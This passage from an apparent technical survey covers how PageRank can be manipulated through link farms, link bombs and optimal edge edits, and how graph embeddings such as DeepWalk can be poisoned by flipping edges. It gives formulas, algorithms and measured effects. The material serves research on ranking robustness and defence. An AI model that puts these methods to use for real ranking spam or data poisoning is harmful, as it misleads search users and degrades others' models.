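The proof compares the factors by which nodes' scores grow. Any other node gets its score partly from walks that pass through an endpoint and partly from walks that never touch either one. The first part is a fixed combination of the two endpoints' scores, so it cannot grow by a larger factor than both of them, and the new edge does not increase the second part. One of the endpoints therefore has the largest growth factor in the graph, and any node that was behind it stays behind. It follows that an attacker who lowers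 a rival's PageRank by adding an edge between them must raise their own.

Boldi, Furia and Vigna looked for such cases in a graph of about two million film actors, with 230 million edges joining pairs who appeared in the same film. They chose pairs at random or matched actors from the top 0.01% with actors from the bottom quarter, and computed PageRank with ε = 0.15 before and after adding an edge between them. About 4% of the pairs violated monotonicity. In one example, appearing in a film together would raise Meryl Streep's score but lower that of the much less prominent Yasuhiro Tsushima, and actors who had ranked below him, such as Anne-Mary Brown and Jill Corso, would overtake him. Because some pairs were chosen deliberately, the 4% is not an estimate for new edges in general, but the experiment shows that violations occur outside constructed examples.

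### How stable rankings are on real graphs

Chien and colleagues also measured how much PageRank changed between two crawls of the web, made in May and November 2000. The first crawl had more than 61 million pages and 259 million links between different domains. More than 17 million links had changed, and the total change in scores was 0.12 out of a possible 2. They did not report how many pairs of pages reversed their order.

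Changing α, often called the damping factor, can also reorder pages even when the graph stays the same. A higher α gives more weight to long walks, which favours some pages over others. Son, Christensen and colleagues (2012) tested this in *PageRank and rank-reversal dependence on the damping factor*, using all 281,903 pages of Stanford University's web domain, collected in 2002. Raising α from 0.85 to 0.95 reversed the order of about 1.6 billion pairs of pages, or 4% of the total, a ranking distance of about 0.02. Even among the top 50 pages, positions changed by up to three times their original value.

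Son and colleagues attribute the reversals to groups of pages with many internal links and few links leading out. A walker who enters such a group stays there long if restarts are rare, so the group's pages gain as α rises. Link farms have a very similar structure. The order on the Stanford graph was most stable at an α of about 0.65, well below the usual 0.85.

Bressan and Peserico (2010), in *Choose the damping, choose the ranking?*, constructed graphs of about two million nodes in which raising the damping factor α from 0.850 to 0.851 completely reverses the order of the top 1,000 nodes. They then examined two real graphs: a 2004 snapshot of Italy's .it domain with about 40 million pages and a 2007 snapshot of the CiteSeer citation database with 700,000 papers.

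Bressan and Peserico compared how much two nodes receive from walks of at most m steps, for every m up to 128. If one node receives at least as much as the other for every m, it scores at least as high for every α, even if α varies with the number of steps since the last restart. Testing a few values of α could not have shown this, because the order can change and change back between them.

They concluded that the rankings were relatively stable, though the results for short lists were weak:

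| | .it pages | CiteSeer papers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top k certain to stay there, k below 200 | 10–20% | about 5% |
| Share of the top k certain to stay there, k above 10,000 | 40–50% | 50–60% |

These shares are conservative, because a node that always holds 10th place may not count as certain to stay in the top 10 if different nodes take the nine places above it at different values of α. For long lists, a set of 1.5k to 2.5k nodes was enough to include every node that could enter the top k.

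The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Son and colleagues changed α by 0.1 and found that 96% of pairs kept their order, so the ranking as a whole was fairly stable. Bressan and Peserico allowed every possible α and found that only a small part of a short list was certain to stay on it, which is far from stable, though much better than in their constructed graphs. They also measured membership of the list rather than order, and a top 50 can keep the same members while they change places. The data also differ. Stanford's graph consists of links within one domain, whereas Bressan and Peserico removed such links from the .it graph and merged pages generated from the same template. This probably removed many of the closely linked groups that cause reversals.

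Neither study shows how well an order resists chosen edits. A change in α affects all walks according to their length, so nobody can aim it at a particular page, whereas an attacker can pick the edit that harms a given target. In the three-page graph where A and B link to each other and C links to A, page A ranks above B for every α between 0 and 1, yet pointing C's only link at B instead reverses them. So a pair can pass Bressan and Peserico's test and still be reversed by a single edit.

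Xie, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Auditing the Sensitivity of Graph-based Ranking with Visual Analytics*, came closer to testing chosen edits. They deleted each of the 734 users of a sampled Facebook network in turn, recomputed PageRank, and added up the changes in everyone else's position. Most of the users whose removal had the largest effects ranked near the top, but user 136, in 312th place, had the fourth-largest effect. Deleting this user moved 482 others up and 162 down. Xie and colleagues had expected those ranked below user 136 to move up, but the falls were larger than the rises, and most of the falls were among user 136's direct neighbours. A low-ranked node can therefore still have a large influence on the order. However, deleting a user removes all of that user's edges at once, which is a much larger edit than flipping a few edges.

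## Theory: how hard it is to find the best edits

An attacker may know that a few edits can change a page's PageRank but not which edits to make. An attacker who controls d links can switch each one on or off, which gives 2^d possible graphs. With 40 links, there are more than a trillion graphs, too many to try one by one.

Computer scientists usually call a problem easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also provide one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is NP-complete if its own solutions can be checked in polynomial time. NP-hard problems have polynomial-time algorithms only if P = NP, which most researchers doubt but nobody has disproved.

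The best edits are easy to find on a connected undirected graph without restarts, where a node's PageRank is its degree divided by twice the number of edges. Csáji and colleagues point out that an attacker can maximize a target's PageRank by keeping every controllable edge that touches it and removing all the other controllable edges. For example, a node with 3 of a graph's 10 edges scores 3/20 = 0.15. Adding an edge to it raises the score to 4/22 = 0.18, and removing an edge elsewhere raises it to 3/18 = 0.17, as long as the graph stays connected.

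### PageRank as a shortest-path problem

On a directed graph, a link from page i to page j helps a target page only if walkers reach the target sooner through j than they otherwise would. That depends on the links on j and on the pages after it. The attacker may control some of those links too, so the attacker's choices of links seem to depend on one another.

Csáji and colleagues resolve this by looking at return times. If a walker returns to page v every 20 steps on average, it spends 1/20 of its time there, so the PageRank of v is one divided by the expected return time. Maximizing the PageRank of v therefore means minimizing its expected return time.

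They split v into a start, which keeps its outgoing links, and a finish, which keeps its incoming links. The aim is to get from start to finish in the fewest expected steps. This is a stochastic shortest path problem, in which a controller chooses an action in each state and chance then determines the next state. Such problems are Markov decision processes, which linear programming can solve in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

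However, a page with m controllable links has 2^m possible actions, one for each subset of links to switch on. Csáji and colleagues avoid this exponential number of actions by placing a helper state on every controllable link. The walker picks one of the page's links at random, whether it is on or off. If the link is off, the helper state sends the walker back to the page to pick again, and the detour doesn't count toward the length of the walk.

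For example, suppose a page has two fixed links and three controllable ones, of which one is on. On each attempt, the walker follows each of the three working links with probability 1/5 and tries again with probability 2/5. The chance of eventually leaving by a given working link is therefore (1/5)/(1 − 2/5) = 1/3, exactly as on the real page. Each helper state has only two actions, on and off, so the number of actions no longer grows exponentially with the number of controllable links.

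Restarts need another state per page, because the walker must restart with the same probability however many times it has to pick again. In total, a graph with n pages and d controllable links becomes a problem with 2n + d + 2 states and at most two actions in each. A linear program of similar size finds the best links in polynomial time.

The choices can be made separately because the same set of links minimizes the expected time to reach the target from every page.

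### Policy iteration

Csáji and colleagues also give a more direct algorithm, PageRank Iteration, which is a form of policy iteration, a standard method for Markov decision processes. Without restarts, it works as follows:

1. Switch on all the controllable links.
2. For every page i, compute H(i), the expected number of steps from i to the target v. For v itself, H(v) is the expected return time. This requires solving one system of linear equations.
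3. Go through all controllable links, including those now off. Switch the link from i to j on if H(i) ≥ H(j) + 1, and off otherwise. The right side is the expected time for a walker who takes the link.
4. If any link has changed, return to step 2. Otherwise stop. The highest possible PageRank of v is 1/H(v).

In the earlier ring of four pages, A links to B, B to C, C to D, and D back to A. The target is D, and the attacker controls two possible extra links, from A to C and from B to A. With both links on, a walker takes an average of 1 step to reach D from C, 3 steps from A or B, and 4 steps to return after leaving D. The attacker keeps the link from A to C because going from A through C takes 2 steps on average, which is less than the current 3. The attacker turns off the link from B to A because going from B through A takes 4, which is more than the current 3.

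In the next round, the times are 1 step from C, 2 from B and 2.5 from A, and the return time is 3.5. The tests now change nothing, so the algorithm stops. D's PageRank has risen from 0.25 to 0.286. With both links on, it would have been 0.25, the same as with neither.

Each round is fast, but the total time depends on the number of rounds. Hollanders, Delvenne and Jungers proved in *Policy Iteration is well suited to optimize PageRank* (2011) that with a fixed reset probability, this number grows at most like n² log(nδ)/ε, where δ is the size of the input in bits. If all the controllable links leave a single page, there are at most as many rounds as controllable links. For the problem without restarts, they conjectured that a polynomial number of rounds is always enough, although policy iteration can take exponentially many on other Markov decision processes.

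They generated more than 200 million random graphs and never needed more rounds than there were controllable links. These graphs had only 5 to 15 nodes and 3 to 10 controllable links, so the search could easily have missed rare bad cases in larger graphs. Such cases would matter little to an attacker in practice, since the linear program can be solved in polynomial time.

The same approach finds the lowest score a page can have, by making the return time as long as possible. Someone who wants to harm a rival would use this version. The approach also gives the range of a page's possible scores when some links are unknown, and researchers have adapted it to prove that certain attacks on graph neural networks must fail. However, it optimizes a page's score, and the best score does not always give the best rank.

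*Ergodic Control and Polyhedral approaches to PageRank Optimization* (Fercoq, Akian and colleagues, 2011) extends the result from one page to a whole site. A site's owner can maximize its total PageRank, or its income from clicks on certain links, in polynomial time if the choice of links on one page does not restrict the choice on another. The method takes about log n times as long as computing PageRank once. The paper also gives conditions under which all the owner's pages should link to one "master" page.

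### Restrictions that make the problem hard

A website's owner may be able to buy a link on either of two other websites, but not both. Csáji and colleagues proved that with such mutually exclusive pairs of links, deciding whether a page can reach a given PageRank is NP-complete.

Their proof starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The input is a list of clauses such as "x or not-y or z", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The proof turns the clauses into a graph:

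- A source page links to one page per clause, and each clause page links to itself.
- Each clause page also has three controllable links to a sink page, one for each of its three terms. The sink links back to the source.
- A link for x excludes every link for not-x, and only one of a clause's three links may be on.

If some assignment satisfies every clause, each clause page can have a link to the sink, and a walker who leaves the sink returns in at most 77 steps on average. If no assignment does, the walker can leave at least one clause page only by restarting, and the average return takes at least 99 steps. Anyone who could find the sink's highest possible PageRank could therefore solve 3SAT.

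The proof works only if restarts are very rare. It sets the restart probability ε to 1/(100m), where m is the number of clauses, so ε shrinks as m grows. Csáji and colleagues left open whether the problem is also hard when ε is fixed at a value such as 0.15.

Mutually exclusive links are difficult to handle when they leave different pages, because the algorithm can no longer choose each page's links separately. Hollanders and colleagues show that an either-or choice between two links on the same page, if the page has no others, still fits the shortest-path problem. When limits connect several pages, a heuristic may still find good solutions. The one Fercoq and colleagues tested came within 1.7% of the optimum.

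A limit on the number of links also makes the problem hard. A new incoming link always raises a page's PageRank, so an attacker with no limit should add every available link to the target. An attacker limited to k links has to choose which pages they come from. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 pages out of 1,000, and Martin Olsen proved that finding the best set of k pages is NP-hard. This restriction is closer to most attacks in the research literature, which limit how many edges the attacker can flip.

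The value of adding a link to the target page depends on which other links are added. If page x sends most of its walkers to page y, and y gets a link to the target, a link from x adds less than it would alone, because many of x's walkers already reach the target through y. Ranking pages by PageRank divided by one plus their number of outgoing links, and choosing the top ones, therefore may not give the best set, even though each of those pages would pass the most score to the target on its own.

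*An approximation algorithm for the link building problem* (2012) shows that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can let the user choose a percentage and always get within it of the best score, in time polynomial in both the input's size and the reciprocal of that percentage. The problem is also W[1]-hard in k, so there is probably no exact algorithm that stays fast on large graphs whenever k is small. However, the paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees at least a fixed fraction of the best possible PageRank. An attacker rarely needs the very best set of links, so the problem's NP-hardness does little to protect the target's rivals.

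*A Note on Valid Inequalities for PageRank Optimization with Edge Selection Constraints* (Yang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) overstates the hardness of this problem by claiming that no polynomial-time approximation method exists for it unless P = NP. The paper uses the easy problem, without the restrictions, to help solve hard ones exactly. No choice that respects the restrictions can beat the best choice without them, so solving the easy problem quickly gives a limit on what is possible. An exact search can compute this limit with one link forced on or off, and use it to rule out many combinations without trying them.

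### Prescribing the scores of many pages

*Target PageRank* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies how to set many nodes' scores at once, as when an online shop wants its recommendation links to give each product a fair share of attention. Given a graph, a desired PageRank for each node in a target set, and a number B, the task is to add exactly B edges, which may duplicate existing ones, so that every target node gets its desired score.

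Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete. Unlike the 3SAT proof, theirs works at a fixed reset probability. They reduce from the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with the same sum and the same number of members. Each number becomes a node without outgoing edges, and two central nodes link to it, with more copies of the link for larger numbers. The budget allows one new edge per number. The central nodes can reach their target total only if every number node links to one of them, and they reach their individual target scores only if the two groups are balanced.

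The problem stays hard if the budget is a maximum instead of an exact number, even with only two target nodes.

Finding the closest possible match is also hard, where the error is the sum of the absolute differences between actual and desired scores. An algorithm that guaranteed an error within a constant factor of the minimum would have to find a perfect match whenever one exists, because the minimum error is then zero. Deciding whether a perfect match exists is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can give such a guarantee for any constant factor unless P = NP.

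The hardness proof depends on telling an error of exactly zero from a tiny one, a difference that doesn't matter in practice to a shop or an attacker. As Gupta and colleagues note, the proof does not rule out an algorithm that always gets within a small fixed distance of the best match.

They propose three heuristics, all of which add edges in batches and recompute PageRank after each batch:

- **G1** sorts the nodes by how far their scores are above or below the desired values, and links those with the largest excess to those with the largest shortfall. It can also add links from high-scoring to low-scoring nodes outside the target set.
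- **G2** draws random candidate edges between similar groups of nodes, estimates how much each would reduce the error, and adds the best ones.
- **Random Walk Hungarian (RWH)** starts random walks at the candidate nodes. It chooses sources whose walks often visit nodes with too much score, and destinations whose walks often visit nodes with too little. It then pairs them so that the linked products are as similar as possible.

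The tests used four graphs built from Amazon reviews, with about 63,000 electronics products, 368,000 books, 958,000 sports products and 2.7 million items of clothing. An algorithm computed ten related items for each product from customer ratings, so the links are not Amazon's own recommendations. In most tests, the desired scores were proportional to average ratings. The initial errors ranged from 1.05 to 1.70, and the budgets were 0.5% to 1.5% of the existing edges.

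All three heuristics reduced the error, though each further increase in the budget helped less. RWH usually came closest to the desired scores and added links between more similar products. It did worse on clothing when the target set was a random tenth of the products plus everything within two links of them. Only 0.05% of the clothing nodes had scores that were too high, but some were so high that a new link from one of those nodes pushed its destination far above the desired value. G2 did better there because it checks the effect of each edge before adding it. G2 was also the slowest of the three, and G1 the fastest.

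Gupta and colleagues have not yet compared the heuristics with exact solutions on small graphs, so it is unclear how much better the best edits within the same budget would be.

An attacker could use the same methods with different target scores, such as a higher score for their own product and unchanged scores for its neighbours. But 1% of the edges in the book graph is about 37,000 new links, and the heuristics may add them to any product's page. A shop can make such changes to its own recommendations, but a seller normally cannot.

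### What a link farm gains

A spammer who owns many pages can work out the gain from a simple link farm by hand. As before, K pages that link only to a target t, and receive no links themselves, each pass on αε/n. If s is the score that t receives from pages outside the farm, and t has no links that lead back to itself, then

π_t = s + ε/n + αK(ε/n) = s + (ε/n)(1 + αK)

The spammer can do better by pointing all of t's own links at the farm. The farm pages then receive απ_t together, and return a fraction α of it:

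π_t = s + ε/n + α(Kε/n + απ_t)

Solving for π_t gives

π_t = [s + (ε/n)(1 + αK)] / (1 − α²)

At ε = 0.15, linking back to the farm multiplies the score of the target t by 3.6, including the part that comes from outside. The factor is the same whether t links to one farm page or all of them. With 1,000 farm pages and nothing from outside, t scores 128 times the average if it doesn't link back and 460 times if it does.

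Each further farm page raises the target's score by α/(1 + α), or about 0.46, times the average score. The gain per page never falls, so someone who can create pages almost for free can raise the target to any multiple of the average. About 2,200 farm pages bring the target to 1,000 times the average.

### Why attackers should not link to one another

In a link bomb, a group of people link to a page that belongs to someone else, whereas the target of a link farm belongs to the spammer. Bloggers used a link bomb to make the US president's biography the top Google result for "miserable failure". Adalı, Liu and Magdon-Ismail asked in *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs* (2018) how such a group should arrange its links if each member can change only their own.

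Adalı and colleagues proved that the target gains most if every attacker links to it and to nothing else. The attackers do not help the target more by first raising one another's scores, even though PageRank gives more weight to links from important pages.

A direct link passes on a fraction α of the attacker's score. If the attacker also links to an ally, the score sent through the ally crosses at least two links and shrinks to a fraction α² or less before it reaches the target. This raises the attackers' own scores at the target's expense. The rule from PageRank Iteration also favors linking only to the target, since no route to the target is shorter than one step.

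Adalı and colleagues calculated the target's score for four arrangements on a graph containing only the target and K attackers, all of whom link to the target. The table shows the scores from their formulas at ε = 0.15, as multiples of the target's score without any links.

| Links among the attackers | K = 10 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 851 |
| All link to one leader | 8.9 | 787 |
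| Each links to the next, in a ring | 8.4 | 740 |
| Each links to all the others | 4.6 | 6.6 |

In the last arrangement, each attacker points only one of its K links at the target, so almost all the score keeps circulating among the attackers. The multiple never exceeds 1/ε, or 6.7, no matter how many attackers join.

Direct links also give the target the highest rank it can reach. This needs a separate proof, because another arrangement could raise the target's score by less but its competitors' scores by even less. With direct links, however, any score the attackers send to other pages must pass through the target first. Adalı and colleagues showed that if a page still outranks the target after a direct attack, no other arrangement can lift the target above that page.

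The best attack is therefore hard to recognize, since it looks like unrelated pages that happen to link to the same place. Attackers can hide even this pattern by not linking to the target directly. If every attacker must stay at least ℓ links away, one optimal attack is for them all to link to the same page, ℓ − 1 links from the target. Finding that page generally requires knowing the whole graph, which few outsiders do.

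In tests with 10 attackers on random graphs of 1,000 nodes, the attack usually brought the target to first place when the edges were spread evenly. It usually failed when a few nodes had very many incoming links, as on the web, because the leading pages were too far ahead. The results assume that the search engine computes PageRank on the entire graph. If it used only the pages relevant to a query, an attacker could gain by linking to pages that link to the target but would otherwise be left out.

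### Finding influential edges with gradients

On a large graph, an attacker may prefer a quick estimate of which edges matter most. *AURORA* (Kang, Xia and colleagues, 2018) provides one, developed to explain rankings. The user picks a function f of the scores, such as the sum of their squares, and the program looks for the k edges whose removal would change f the most. Trying every combination takes too long even on small graphs. For a network of 77 characters from *Les Misérables*, searching for the best five edges this way would take more than a day.

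AURORA instead computes a gradient, the rate at which f changes when the weight of a link changes slightly. If f is the sum of squared scores, the gradient for the link from i to j is

2απ_i Σ R_jk π_k

where the sum runs over all pages k, and R_jk is again the expected number of visits to k by a walker who starts at j, before the next restart. A link therefore has a large gradient if walkers often visit the page it leaves, and if those who follow it go on to visit high-scoring pages.

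The formula multiplies a number for page i by a number for page j, so the program needs only two lists of n numbers. Each list takes about as long to compute as PageRank. The program removes the edge with the largest gradient, recomputes both lists, and repeats this k times, so the total time grows in proportion to k times the number of edges.

An attacker targeting a single page t can set f to that page's score, which gives a gradient of απ_i R_jt. The links that most affect t's score therefore run from pages that walkers visit often to pages from which they often reach t.

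The gradient only approximates the effect of removing a link. It treats the weights of the page's other links as fixed, but removing a link makes a walker more likely to follow each of the links that remain. The exact formula for edits to one page accounts for this and for walkers who return to the page, but it requires a separate calculation for each page an attacker might edit.

Kang and colleagues prove that their choice of edges achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total influence. But they define the influence of a set of edges as the sum of the edges' gradients, and choosing the k largest gradients always gives the largest sum. The guarantee therefore adds little, and it does not limit how much less the chosen edges change the scores than the best k edges would.

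The experiments are better evidence. On the three graphs small enough to try all combinations, with 34 to 77 nodes, AURORA's results were very close to the optimum. On larger graphs, it changed the scores more than choosing edges by the degree, PageRank or HITS scores of their endpoints did. In a graph of air traffic between 1,128 US airports in 2017, it chose the routes in both directions between Atlanta and each of Los Angeles, Chicago and Denver, plus the route from Los Angeles to Chicago. Choosing by PageRank would have replaced two of these with routes from Atlanta to Las Vegas and Dallas.

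## Experiments on random-walk embeddings

An attacker can calculate how a new link would change PageRank because the scores satisfy an equation. DeepWalk has no such equation because it trains on sampled random walks. A sampled walk either crosses an edge or doesn't, so the attacker cannot compute a gradient as AURORA does for PageRank. Bojchevski and Günnemann avoided this problem in 2019 by replacing the walks with a matrix.

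### From random walks to a matrix

Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, had proved that DeepWalk implicitly factorizes a matrix that depends only on the graph and the training settings. The calculation starts from

M = vol/(qb) · (P + P² + … + P^q) D⁻¹

where P is the transition matrix, D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees, vol is the sum of all degrees and q is the window size. During training, the program contrasts each pair of nodes from a walk with b random pairs.

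The entry M_ij is the ratio of how often node j occurs within q steps of node i to how often it occurs on walks in general, divided by b. If j takes up 2% of the positions near i but only 0.1% of all positions, the ratio is 20. With b = 5, the entry is 20/5 = 4.

Bojchevski and Günnemann then replace every entry below 1 with 1 and take logarithms. A singular value decomposition writes the resulting matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a weight called a singular value. An embedding with K numbers per node has room for K patterns, and the best one keeps those with the largest weights. The error that remains is

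loss = √(σ²_{K+1} + … + σ²_n)

where σ_1, σ_2 and so on are the singular values from largest to smallest. An attacker can therefore compute how well the best embedding would fit an edited graph without sampling a walk or training anything. This removes the inner half of the nested optimization that makes poisoning hard, and leaves the task of finding the edge flips that raise the loss most.

The proof by Qiu and colleagues assumes infinitely long walks and enough numbers per node to fit every pair of nodes separately. It also requires a connected, undirected graph whose nodes cannot be split into two groups with edges only between the groups. DeepWalk's walks typically have 40 steps, and the original program used a different training method from the one in the proof. The matrix is therefore an approximation, so Bojchevski and Günnemann retrained DeepWalk on the edited graphs to see whether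 the attack worked.

### Estimating the effect of one flip

A graph with 2,810 nodes has almost four million pairs of nodes, too many to repeat the decomposition for each possible flip. Bojchevski and Günnemann instead estimate the effect from the unedited graph. They use the eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors u that satisfy Au = λDu. For such a vector, the average of u over the neighbours of node i is λ times u_i. If the vector is scaled so that Σ d_i u_i² = 1, flipping the edge between i and j changes λ by about

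Δλ = Δw(2u_i u_j − λ(u_i² + u_j²))

where Δw is 1 if the attacker adds the edge and −1 if the attacker removes it. The first term comes from the changed entries of A, and the second from the changed degrees of i and j.

Take two groups of ten people in which everyone is friends with everyone else in the same group, and one friendship joins the groups. The largest eigenvalue is always 1, and the second largest is 0.981 here. Its eigenvector is positive in one group and negative in the other. The two people who link the groups have values of 0.063 and −0.063, and everyone else has 0.0754 or −0.0754. If two of the others become friends across the groups, the formula gives

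Δλ = 2 × 0.0754 × (−0.0754) − 0.981 × (0.0754² + 0.0754²) = −0.0225

The estimated new eigenvalue is 0.959, and the exact one is 0.962. According to the formula, ending a friendship between two other members of the same group changes the eigenvalue by only −0.0002, about a hundredth as much. Eigenvalues close to 1 reflect groups that a walker rarely leaves, and a new edge between groups gives the walker another way out.

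The program applies the formula to every eigenvalue, computes λ + λ² + … + λ^q for each, and divides by the smallest degree in the graph. This gives approximate upper limits on the singular values of the matrix without logarithms, which the program uses to estimate the loss. It leaves out the logarithms because Bojchevski and Günnemann knew of no way to calculate their effect on the singular values. The estimates still had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual loss on 20,000 possible flips in one test graph, compared with 0.11 for estimates from a simpler gradient method.

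The program scores a random sample of 20,000 absent edges as candidates to add. For removals, it considers every edge except one at each node, so that no node ends up isolated. It scores each flip once and chooses the best ones. The eigenvalue calculations take only a few seconds on these graphs.

### What the attack achieved

Bojchevski and Günnemann tested the attack on three graphs. Cora has 2,810 papers and 7,981 citation links, Citeseer has 2,110 papers and 3,668 links, and PolBlogs has 1,222 political blogs and 16,714 links between them. After each attack, Bojchevski and Günnemann retrained DeepWalk and used its embeddings to predict each node's label, such as a paper's topic or a blog's political leaning.

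On PolBlogs, adding 6% more edges lowered classification performance by more than 23%, while removing edges did less damage. On Cora, the attack did at most about 5% more damage than the best simpler method. It still did some damage when half of the nodes were off limits.

A second version of the attack targets one node at a time. It estimates how each flip at the target would change the eigenvectors, and therefore the target's embedding, then picks the flips that give the target the lowest classification margin. When each node in Cora was targeted in turn, 77.89% were misclassified, compared with 33.64% after random flips. Both figures include nodes that the classifier would have misclassified without an attack.

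The budget for each target was its degree plus three, which is tiny compared with the whole graph but enough to remove all of the target's links and add three new ones. The result therefore shows that an attacker who can rewrite a node's entire neighbourhood can usually change its label. It is much weaker evidence of what an attacker could do by changing only one or two links.

Bojchevski and Günnemann also removed edges from Cora with the first version of the attack and trained other models on the altered graph. The table shows the percentage change in each model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy. The comparison method removes edges with high eigenvector centrality, a measure of importance in the network.

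| Model | Attack, 250 edges | Attack, 500 edges | Comparison, 250 edges | Comparison, 500 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | −3.97 | −4.71 | −0.65 | −1.22 |
| node2vec | −2.04 | −3.48 | −0.57 | −0.64 |
| Label propagation | −5.78 | −8.95 | −1.23 | −2.69 |
| GCN | −3.34 | −2.33 | −6.33 | −0.64 |

The attack transferred to node2vec and to label propagation, which spreads known labels along edges without using embeddings. The evidence that it transferred to the graph convolutional network (GCN) is weaker. For both the attack and the simple comparison method, removing twice as many edges did less damage to the GCN, and with 250 edges removed, the comparison method did almost twice as much damage as the attack. Random variation in training could easily produce such a pattern. On Citeseer, by contrast, the attack lowered the GCN's score by 2.21% with 250 removals and 8.61% with 500.

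Neither degree nor centrality explained which edges the attack chose. The 1,000 most harmful edges in Cora, according to the estimated loss, joined nodes of low, medium and high degree, and their centrality was distributed much like that of the other edges. A defender therefore cannot find these edges just by looking for central edges or high-degree nodes.

### Attacks on predicted links

Sun, Tang and colleagues, in *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*, had used the same matrix in 2018 to attack link prediction, in which a program uses the similarity of two nodes' embeddings to predict whether an edge joins them. They work with gradients throughout:

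1. Treat every edge as having a weight between 0 and 1, so that small changes are possible. Absent edges start at a small value such as 0.001, because a weight of exactly 0 would produce no gradient.
2. Compute how each weight affects the matrix, how the matrix affects the embeddings, and how the embeddings affect the similarity scores. The second of these steps is manageable because, if one factor of the matrix stays fixed, each node's embedding is the solution of a least-squares problem.
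3. Repeatedly move the weights in the direction that helps the attacker, keeping them between 0 and 1.
4. Add the absent edges whose weights have come closest to 1. To remove edges instead, pick the existing ones whose weights have come closest to 0.

The test on Cora used equal numbers of real and absent links. It measured average precision, which is 1 if every real link scores above every absent one and about 0.5 for random guessing. Adding 25 edges lowered DeepWalk's average precision from 0.917 to 0.832, and adding 300 lowered it to 0.503. Adding 300 random edges instead gave 0.922. Removing 300 edges lowered DeepWalk's score to 0.835. LINE, another embedding method, fell less with 300 additions, from 0.909 to 0.766.

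These drops are much larger than those for classification, at a similar budget of about 6% of Cora's edges. However, the attacker knew which pairs were in the test set and targeted them, though it could not flip those pairs themselves. The result shows that an attacker can spoil predictions for chosen pairs, but it does not measure the harm to other predictions. Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack on link prediction also targeted chosen pairs. It lowered average precision on Cora by almost 10% after flipping about 12.5% of the edges. In their tests, removals did more harm than additions, the reverse of what Sun and colleagues found.

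An attacker who only wants to make one link look more likely may not need gradients. Sun and colleagues' program tended to connect each target node to the other's neighbours. A simple rule, connecting both targets to the nodes with the highest Personalized PageRank, worked about as well. If the attacker could not change the edges of either target, the program connected their neighbours to each other.

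One test used a network of 1,000 researchers in machine learning and computer security. It aimed to make a link less likely between John C. Mitchell, who works on security, and the statistician Trevor Hastie. Deleting five co-authorships between other people lowered the pair's similarity from 0.67 to 0.37. The two most influential deletions lay on the shortest path between the two men. A separate test added edges to make predictions worse in general. Of the 40 most influential additions, 39 joined researchers from different fields, although such edges made up only 3.6% of the network. A possible reason, suggested by the example with two groups of friends, is that a new edge between groups changes a large eigenvalue far more than an edit inside a group does.

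### Attacks that use labels

Gupta and Chakraborty (2021) argued in *VIKING* that embeddings are useful because linked nodes tend to have the same label, and that an attacker should weaken this tendency directly. Their method, VIKING, computes the share of each node's neighbours that have the same label as the node, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared shares. It makes the flips that lower this number most, without using the embeddings. If three of a node's four neighbours have its label, for example, a new neighbour with a different label lowers the node's share from 0.75 to 0.60.

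VIKING needs all the labels, which an attacker may not have. A second version starts with 10% of them and predicts the rest from DeepWalk embeddings. In most tests, this version also did more damage than the earlier methods.

Gupta and Chakraborty compared VIKING with the attack by Bojchevski and Günnemann. The table shows the F1 score for DeepWalk on Cora after 1,000 flips, or about 12.5% of the edges.

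| Method | Additions | Removals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Random flips | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Bojchevski and Günnemann | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| VIKING | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

VIKING did the most damage when adding edges, but Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack did more when removing them. The edges their attack added did less harm than random ones. Bojchevski and Günnemann had found that adding many random edges and then removing the least harmful worked better than choosing additions directly. In Gupta and Chakraborty's test on PolBlogs with a budget of 6%, a mix of additions and removals chosen by Bojchevski and Günnemann's method lowered the score of one DeepWalk variant only from 0.95 to 0.94. Bojchevski and Günnemann reported a 23% loss at the same budget using additions alone, so the damage depends heavily on how the attacker uses the method.

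The comparison also favours VIKING, because the test measures how well a classifier predicts labels and only VIKING has access to them. The results for link prediction were less consistent. On an artificial graph, every attack method raised DeepWalk's average precision, by 1% to 13%. Gupta and Chakraborty suspected that the graph was too sparse and the budget too small to disrupt its structure.

Their budgets were large relative to the graphs. They reported that 1,000 flips on Citeseer amounted to 18.74% of the edges, but their count of 7,388 edges is about twice the 3,668 in the version that Bojchevski and Günnemann used, probably because they counted each edge in both directions. If so, the true share is about 27%.

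*A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness* (Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues, 2022) tested how much damage simple rules can do, running 14 attacks against nine embedding methods, usually with a budget of 20% of the edges. On Citeseer, adding edges to nodes chosen by their degree lowered classification performance about as much as joining nodes with different labels, so knowing the labels gave the attacker no clear advantage.

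This is consistent with the earlier finding that degree and centrality could not identify the edges one particular attack had chosen, since an attack that uses degrees can still do damage. Mara and colleagues did not test optimized attacks, which they expected to be stronger, so their study does not show how much more damage optimization would do.

Their results also help explain why earlier studies disagreed about additions and removals. For predicting labels, random additions did more damage than random removals when the edits amounted to less than 20% of the edges, and removals did more damage above that level. For recovering the original links from the embeddings, removals were slightly more harmful. Most methods recovered a Facebook network almost perfectly despite large random edits, although node2vec and LINE got worse as more false edges were added.

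An attack that uses labels can even help the defender. Mara and colleagues tested DICE, which removes edges between nodes with the same label and adds edges between nodes with different ones. Changing more edges led to more errors in a network of 219 companies, where 71% of the edges joined companies in the same line of business. But it led to fewer errors in a university database that linked students to courses and never to other students. The new edges there followed the existing pattern, which made the node2vec embeddings of nodes of the same type more similar. VIKING also assumes that edges tend to join nodes with the same label, so it could fail on such graphs too.

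### Variation without an attack

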